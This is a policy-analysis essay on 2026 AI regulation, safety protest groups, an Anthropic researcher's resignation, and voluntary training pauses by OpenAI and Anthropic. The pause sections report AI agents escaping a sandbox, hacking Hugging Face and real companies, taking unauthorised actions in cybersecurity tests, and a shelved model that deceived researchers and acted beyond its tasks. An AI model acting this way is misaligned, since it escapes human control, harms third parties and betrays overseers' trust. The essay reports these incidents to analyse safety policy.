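| California's SB 53 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed after amendments that weakened it |
| Colorado's AI Act | Replaced by a weaker law |
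| Moratorium on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Not yet passed |

In 2023 no state required frontier developers to disclose how they handled catastrophic risks. Two large states have since passed laws that do. Opponents blocked one strict bill and weakened two other laws, but what remains is still more than existed before, and the audit requirement that Newsom vetoed has reappeared in the FRONTIER Act. The safety bills backfired only if states or Congress would have passed stronger rules by now had nobody proposed SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, and nothing in this sequence of events suggests that they would have.

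The bills could still backfire if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them. The Senate's 99–1 vote makes this unlikely, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, told CNBC there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing". A weak federal law is a more realistic danger. If it barred stricter state rules for years, it could leave the country with less protection than California and New York would eventually have provided.

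The industry won most of its concessions outside elections. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost a year before Leading the Future existed, Hochul secured her amendments six months before the Manhattan primary, and Colorado changed its law during a lawsuit. Most voters dislike AI but rank it low among their concerns, so a governor who weakens a technical bill risks little at the next election, while companies pay close attention to every clause. Campaigners who judge their success by elections may therefore overlook the concessions that companies win elsewhere.

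The industry's response broadly fits the research on gay rights by Bishin and colleagues, who found that opponents mobilised but public opinion did not turn against gay rights. A few wealthy investors supplied much of Leading the Future's money, just as a few large donors paid for the campaign against the Iowa judges. There is no sign that the safety bills turned voters against regulation. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Only a survey that had followed the same people since before the bills could rule out a small backlash in public opinion.

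However, the Iowa campaign removed its targets, while the AI industry's campaign achieved much less. The industry had few sympathetic voters to mobilise, unlike the Iowa organisers, and in Manhattan a rival network spent about twice as much to defend the industry's target. A safety law could fare worse if it lacks a well-funded defender or if the public sides with the companies on the issue.

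## AI protest, public warnings and the standing of safety advocates

Legislators who write safety bills rely on outside advocates to explain the risks and defend the bills in public. In AI, these advocates range from policy researchers to activists whom police have arrested for blocking a company's doors. Some of the researchers fear that officials will trust them less because of the activists, which would help companies that want fewer rules.

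### From policy institutes to Stop AI

Most advocates have worked behind the scenes, as safety researchers at AI companies, government officials or analysts at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits such people with the testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act, among other results. These gains proved fragile. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the EU planned to weaken and delay its law. (Transformer is a news site whose backers also fund AI safety work.)

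ControlAI, founded in 2023, campaigns in public but holds no demonstrations. It runs advertisements and persuaded British members of parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023 and named it after the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, which published that letter, is now the group's largest funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI has local chapters in several countries, and its protests are usually small.

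Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, and PauseAI forbids breaking the law. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman.

| Group | Main demand | Usual tactics | Position on breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy institutes | Specific rules, such as testing and disclosure | Research and meetings with officials | Work within it |
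| ControlAI | Government action on extinction risk | Advertising and lobbying | Works within it |
| PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems | Small protests and lobbying | Forbids it |
| Stop AI | No artificial general intelligence | Blockades and disruption of events | Accepts it, but officially rejects violence |

Stop AI has also treated other safety advocates as opponents. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference for effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much AI safety work. The protester called the speaker, who chaired Anthropic's oversight trust, a murderer. Another protester interrupted an event with Yoshua Bengio.

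### The lockdown and the attacks

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following April.

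PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. However, Transformer's guide notes that PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024.

The first attack on an AI executive came five months later. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, a man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was allegedly carrying a document about "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

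Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Two shootings took place in the same month as the firebombing, but neither is clearly the same kind of attack. A few days after the firebombing, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's property, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026), which gave no motive. *A councilmember backed a data center project* (Angelo, 2026) reports that on 6 April an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre found 13 bullet holes in his home and a note reading "No Data Centers". The councillor has no role at an AI company, and the note was about data centres rather than the dangers of advanced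 AI.

Both protest groups and the Future of Life Institute condemned the firebombing. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages on its public forum over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Stop AI said he had joined its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after getting a firm yes.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and argued that ignoring people's concerns can itself push a few of them towards extremes. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, also rejected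 blaming the safety community, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was time to consider how to stop people from developing extremist ideas. One attack by a man who may have been psychotic is not enough evidence to tell which of them is right about its causes.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Two months before the lockdown, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned safety advocates in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. Part of his argument is about reputation. Few people outside a small expert community know much about AI safety, so a visible protest will shape what most officials think of the field. Opponents can then blame researchers for any mistake a protester makes, especially if the two groups share funders.

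Leicht also thinks building a movement would make genuine public support look manufactured. In his view, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed ordinary voters opposed it. If safety funders had organised that opposition beforehand, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as the work of an interest group. PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks a much larger push by the populist right overshadowed its efforts.

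Leicht also worries that a movement would drift from its purpose. Popular movements need simple demands that last for years, whereas the most useful AI rules change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can use death counts to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects more familiar causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of large companies, to take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do little about catastrophic risk. He recommends narrower organisations, such as the youth group Encode, which can speak for a particular set of people.

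### Replies from those who want a movement

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that movements benefit from a mix of tactics, provided their members agree on an overall goal. Her example was Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the blockades, but according to Social Change Lab's research they greatly increased attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Rogers accepted that violence can tarnish a whole movement, and she was unsure whether people worried about extinction, copyright and data centres could ever agree on one goal.

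Felix De Simone of PauseAI US argues that a pause is already popular and that his group's job is to turn that support into action. He also thinks the climate movement learned not to trust industry, while some safety researchers still see certain AI companies as the good guys. Other campaigners doubt that staying moderate helps them much, because the industry fought even California's SB 1047, which they considered moderate.

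The 2026 elections give some support to Leicht's prediction of drift, since public anger was mostly about data centres and jobs rather than catastrophic risk. However, safety campaigners did not create that anger, and it would probably have arisen without them. If they had stayed out of popular politics, the subject would still have drawn public attention, and others would have decided what the public demanded.

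### How the flank research applies

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He thinks this is unlikely for groups that safety funders have helped build. Events since November 2025 allow a partial check of his argument.

The groups are separate in most formal ways, with different leaders, rules and demands, and Stop AI insults the people it would supposedly discredit. But a casual reader would find them much harder to tell apart, because they have similar names and a shared history, both talk about stopping dangerous AI, and Moreno-Gama had joined both groups' forums. Stop AI also began with a split over tactics, as did the groups in Dasch and colleagues' American experiment, in which the moderates gained little.

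Moderates quickly and publicly distanced themselves. In the Austrian experiment, a moderate climate group gained support when it did the same. But the experiments concerned organised groups that chose radical tactics. The April attacker had no role in either organisation, and even Stop AI condemned him, so the moderates had no violent group to contrast themselves with.

Whether support for regulation fell afterwards is the hardest part to check, because pollsters asked different questions before and after. The British figures come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as reported in Transformer. The later American figures come from NBC News, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and a Quinnipiac poll included in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

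| Poll | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | British public | 62% would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, latest before the lockdown | British public | 72% gave the same answer |
| NBC News, March 2026 | US voters | 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Americans | 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
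| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly |

Only the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the same question twice, and both of its surveys came before the lockdown. The 57% and 73% figures come from questions that measure different things, so the rise between them is not a trend. Neither autumn question mentions regulation, although people who think AI is moving too fast may well favour rules that slow it. AP-NORC found that majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast, so the subject has not yet divided Americans by party as climate change has.

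These figures make a collapse in public concern very unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four percentage points by chance, so a fall of two points would be undetectable even with identical questions. Other events also pushed opinion in the opposite direction. Between April and October, AI agents broke out of tests and hacked real companies, and several company leaders called for a slowdown. If those events raised support for regulation by eight points and the firebombing lowered it by two, polls would show a rise of six, and the attack would seem to have done no harm.

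A comparison group would help. If a polling company was interviewing people about AI on 10 April, researchers could compare those who answered just before the attack with those who answered just after it. They could also follow the same people over time, as Social Change Lab did for the British motorway blockade.

Leicht is more concerned with officials than with the public, and no survey has measured how much officials trust safety experts. Officials' actions show no obvious loss of trust. In June, two months after the firebombing, Trump signed his order on testing frontier models, and two members of Congress released the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. But officials were reacting to what new models could do, and they might have gone further if the attack had never happened. The harm Leicht predicted to expert advocates is plausible, but no one has detected it so far.

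### A warning from inside Anthropic

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful.

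Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time two senior employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building AI.

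The post spread widely. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence and wrote to the prime minister and the head of the United Nations, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic replied that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks. It also said it would support a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases.

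Coxon's resignation was not the kind of protest tested in the flank experiments. He didn't block any doors, and resigning harmed nobody, unlike the tactics that reduced support for activists in those experiments. He gave up a valuable job, which made it hard to accuse him of seeking attention for money, and he knew the companies from the inside.

The warning may also have made the protesters seem less extreme, as a radical flank is supposed to do for moderates. Before September, critics could dismiss talk of extinction as something said by protesters outside OpenAI's gates. That became harder once Anthropic's own head of alignment science was talking about it too. No survey has tested whether the warning had this effect, and the Quinnipiac poll from the same month cannot show how much of the concern it found was due to Coxon.

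The resignation did not visibly move money away from Anthropic. On 19 November the company sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, a record. The same day, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones with little human help.

### "Not a safe AI company"

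On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, by a coalition it had organised. The statement ends by declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urging readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". It had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

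The signers rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several Nobel laureates, and leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, a co-founder of xAI, and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

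*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' reasons. They say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The last charge is disputed, since Anthropic has also backed state safety laws. But in October, a draft federal bill leaked that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected strongly to the bill's terms. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft was a legal version of ideas the company had already published, and did not include everything the company wanted.

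In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson repeated the company's "race to the top" argument and said the company remained true to its vision. The argument explains why Anthropic builds powerful AI at all, but it does not address the complaint that Anthropic has weakened its promises.

Supporters of the statement can argue that it holds a leading company to its word. Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it attract researchers, customers and investors. If the company could keep those benefits after dropping a commitment, neither it nor its rivals would have much reason to keep the next one. Some safety researchers deny that Anthropic is the careful option. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

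The opposing worry is that the statement shifts legitimacy from Anthropic to companies that promised less. It mentions Anthropic's rivals only as other companies in the race and condemns Anthropic alone, because Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This criticism concerns the gap between a company's words and its conduct, and the company with the largest gap could still be the most careful if its competitors had promised almost nothing. A customer or official who sees only the headline may conclude that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals.

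How much this matters depends on how careful Anthropic really is. By the break-even rule, losing customers and staff to rivals raises total risk only if Anthropic is safer than those rivals and enough of its work moves to them. A loss of trust in Anthropic might lead officials to regulate every developer instead of relying on a good one, which would lower the risk.

There is no sign yet of a shift to rivals. The share sale succeeded, and although Anthropic's market value fell in the following days, investors had many other reasons to sell. The effect on companies' safety promises may matter more in the long run. Anthropic had already warned investors that its position on safety could bring "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It now faces criticism from safety advocates as well, and a competitor might decide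 that it is more prudent to promise nothing. The next safety policies from OpenAI, Google and xAI will provide some evidence of whether those companies are making firmer commitments or quietly removing existing ones.

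## What rivals did when a developer slowed down voluntarily

AI companies often say that they cannot slow down alone because a rival would take the lead. If they are right, a company that practices unilateral restraint (slowing down or limiting its products without a binding promise from its rivals) loses its influence and makes nobody safer. According to formal models, rivals may instead slow down in response. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training and some products, which allows a first, rough check of how rivals respond.

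### The promise Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. It committed to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

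Here Anthropic applied the displacement argument to its own promises. It added that the situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a prediction rather than on anything its rivals had done.

The new policy makes delay depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
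| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in a sensitive field, such as AI itself. The table omits what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case.

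Competition was one of several reasons for the change. In a blog post, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it doubted one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. But an executive stressed competition to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

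Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and add that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. On balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would probably have broken, but they saw two drawbacks to the change. It gave up the credible signal of serious danger that a real pause would have sent, and other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

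Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that AI companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### Do rivals copy good behaviour?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had copied Anthropic before, adopting policies broadly similar to its original one within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have adopted similar policies. But publishing a policy costs much less than delaying a product, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

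Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks good practices spread largely through hiring. Many recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

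Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, builds on that admission, arguing that competitors who imitate Anthropic will copy its pursuit of superintelligence as well as its precautions. He considers those precautions badly inadequate, so he doesn't think competing on both is worthwhile. He also suspects that some recruits praise whatever they expect Anthropic to like.

### Pauses after accidents

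The first real slowdowns followed accidents. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the suspended training had resumed by the end of August.

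OpenAI paused again in September, after one of its agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for training or testing, and reached the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models. It said this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but gave no figure.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

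Shelving a finished model is a real but limited sacrifice. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models a week before, so its customers still had new products. OpenAI could also apply what it learned from the failed model to the next one.

### Calls to slow down together

Meanwhile, both companies were asking for a collective slowdown. In June, Anthropic had called for an option to pause jointly, and 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies added their own call in July. At the end of August, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the industry's pace.

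Amodei's first essay on the subject followed in September. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development.
3. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council the same month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Shared standards would not by themselves slow anyone down. Anthropic could take only the first of Amodei's three steps on its own, and it has since begun working with embedded evaluators. That autumn's White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

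### Two announcements on one day

On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress disappoints him.

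The delay came with other measures, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes:

- When a new model is more capable than any before it, Anthropic's researchers will wait 14 days before using it to help develop its successors. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait.
- Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and some launches have slipped.
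- Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building more capable models to safety and security work. More than 100 others are now following, including some of the most senior.

The February policy would probably not have required the delay. Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that its AI met the company's threshold for dramatically speeding up research. But the policy requires a delay only when a company has a clear lead or all its rivals have strong safeguards, and Amodei described American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". So Anthropic slowed down in roughly the situation where it had refused to promise a delay nine months before.

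Later that day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies keep people in charge by agreeing on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They announced no new delay, though Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions OpenAI's September pause alongside Anthropic's.

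### A yardstick for a shared limit

Companies can agree on a limit only if they can measure what they are limiting. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*) and had published OpenAI's scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

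A limit on perplexity could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models this way. Both companies had suspended this kind of training over the summer because of what their agents did.

According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A perplexity score does not measure this directly, so companies would still have to agree on the score at which monitoring becomes unreliable.

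### How rivals responded

The table separates statements from actions. It covers only what outsiders could see.

| Step in 2026 | Words or action | What a rival visibly did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | Words | No clear response |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Action | Anthropic paused some training that summer, after its own incidents |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace (September) | Words, and outside evaluators | Altman backed shared standards the same month |
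| OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Action | Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run two months later |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and adds a 14-day wait (November) | Action | OpenAI proposed limits but announced no new delay |

No rival visibly sped up because another developer had slowed down. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so its statement cannot have been a response.

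It is harder to show that one company's restraint caused another's. In the summer both companies had the same reason to stop, since their own agents had misbehaved, and each would probably have paused regardless of what the other did. The order of events in the autumn fits slightly better with one company slowing in response to another. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by about as much as Anthropic now planned to slow, which made it easier for Anthropic to delay. But the same commenter suggested that Anthropic had also become less worried about Chinese companies, which were finding it harder to learn from American models.

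The November delay is too recent to judge. Companies rarely reveal when they start a training run, and a model that a rival rushed into training in December might not appear until well into 2027.

### Why six weeks may buy only three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", but the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose race scenario Gan used, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group expects waiting periods to have a much larger effect.

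| Measure | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait, as Amodei wants in law | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

The pretraining delay achieves so little because research continues. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks running experiments with the models they already have, and some of the computing power set aside for pretraining may be free for that work. When the run starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during the weeks it is late.

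That loss can be small. As a rough example, suppose the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late then loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. The 6% is invented, and the Project's model is far more detailed, but the example shows why a six-week delay need not set progress back by six weeks.

A waiting period works differently because it applies again to each new model. It also sets a company back more as AI does more of its research, since one whose research is mostly automated loses a lot by using an older model. That is probably why the later milestone slips by nearly twice as much as the earlier one.

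The estimates depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so the company could still use minor upgrades immediately. The 14-day figures also require Anthropic to keep the wait in place throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, which is when the company would be most tempted to drop it. All the figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Moving more than 100 people away from capability work might slow Anthropic more than the training delay does.

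The leading developer can delay briefly without losing its lead. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it delays by one month, it still builds the first dangerous system, a month later than it would have. If it delays by five months, the rival builds the first one after a three-month delay, and the other two months only change who is first. This assumes that the rival keeps to its own pace. A delay by any company other than the leader does not postpone the first system at all.

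### Pausing and China

Amodei and the forecasters both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how much and about whether to stop before negotiating.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. He wants companies to slow down during the most dangerous period "enough to navigate it safely", with a federal law requiring all of them to do so.

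Lifland thinks Amodei is too optimistic about how long safety will take. He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, so reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown within the United States cannot last long enough, and China would probably have to take part.

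He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

Lifland does not propose to let China win either. His plan would give up part of the American lead for a chance of an agreement. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a three-month pause for talks would use up between a quarter and a half of it if China continued at full speed. The pause is worthwhile if an agreement is fairly likely and making the technology safe takes many years. It is a poor choice if China would exploit it, or if a few extra months at the end of the race would be enough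 for safety. Events in 2026 do not test either point, because the pauses so far were short, partial and confined to American companies.

The two also disagree about method. Amodei would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would directly limit the research, which the pretraining delay barely affects, and officials would not have to judge whether each new model is safe.

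### Do slowdowns suit the leaders?

Some people suspect that the companies asking for a slowdown have commercial reasons. A leading company might welcome limits that stop others from overtaking it, and calling its products dangerous advertises how powerful they are. One LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing". The company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought it suspicious that the delay would end around the time the new Congress was seated.

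Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This counts against the claim that restraint drives investors away, at least for a company that had raised $81 billion eleven days before. But unconfirmed rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend, and investors may have taken the delay as a sign that its next model was exceptionally powerful.

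Other facts fit the cynical explanation less well. Moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, out of the teams that build models is expensive, and a company that only wanted publicity could have announced the delay without moving anyone. Amodei also wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and a company seeking protection from competitors would hardly need either. Limits that apply only at the frontier can also hurt the leader most, since companies further behind may continue at full speed until they reach the same point.

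Motives matter less if outsiders can check what a company does. A rival has little reason to match a delay that might not be real. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could in principle confirm whether pretraining stopped in November and whether researchers respect the 14-day wait, if the company lets them see the records and publish what they find.
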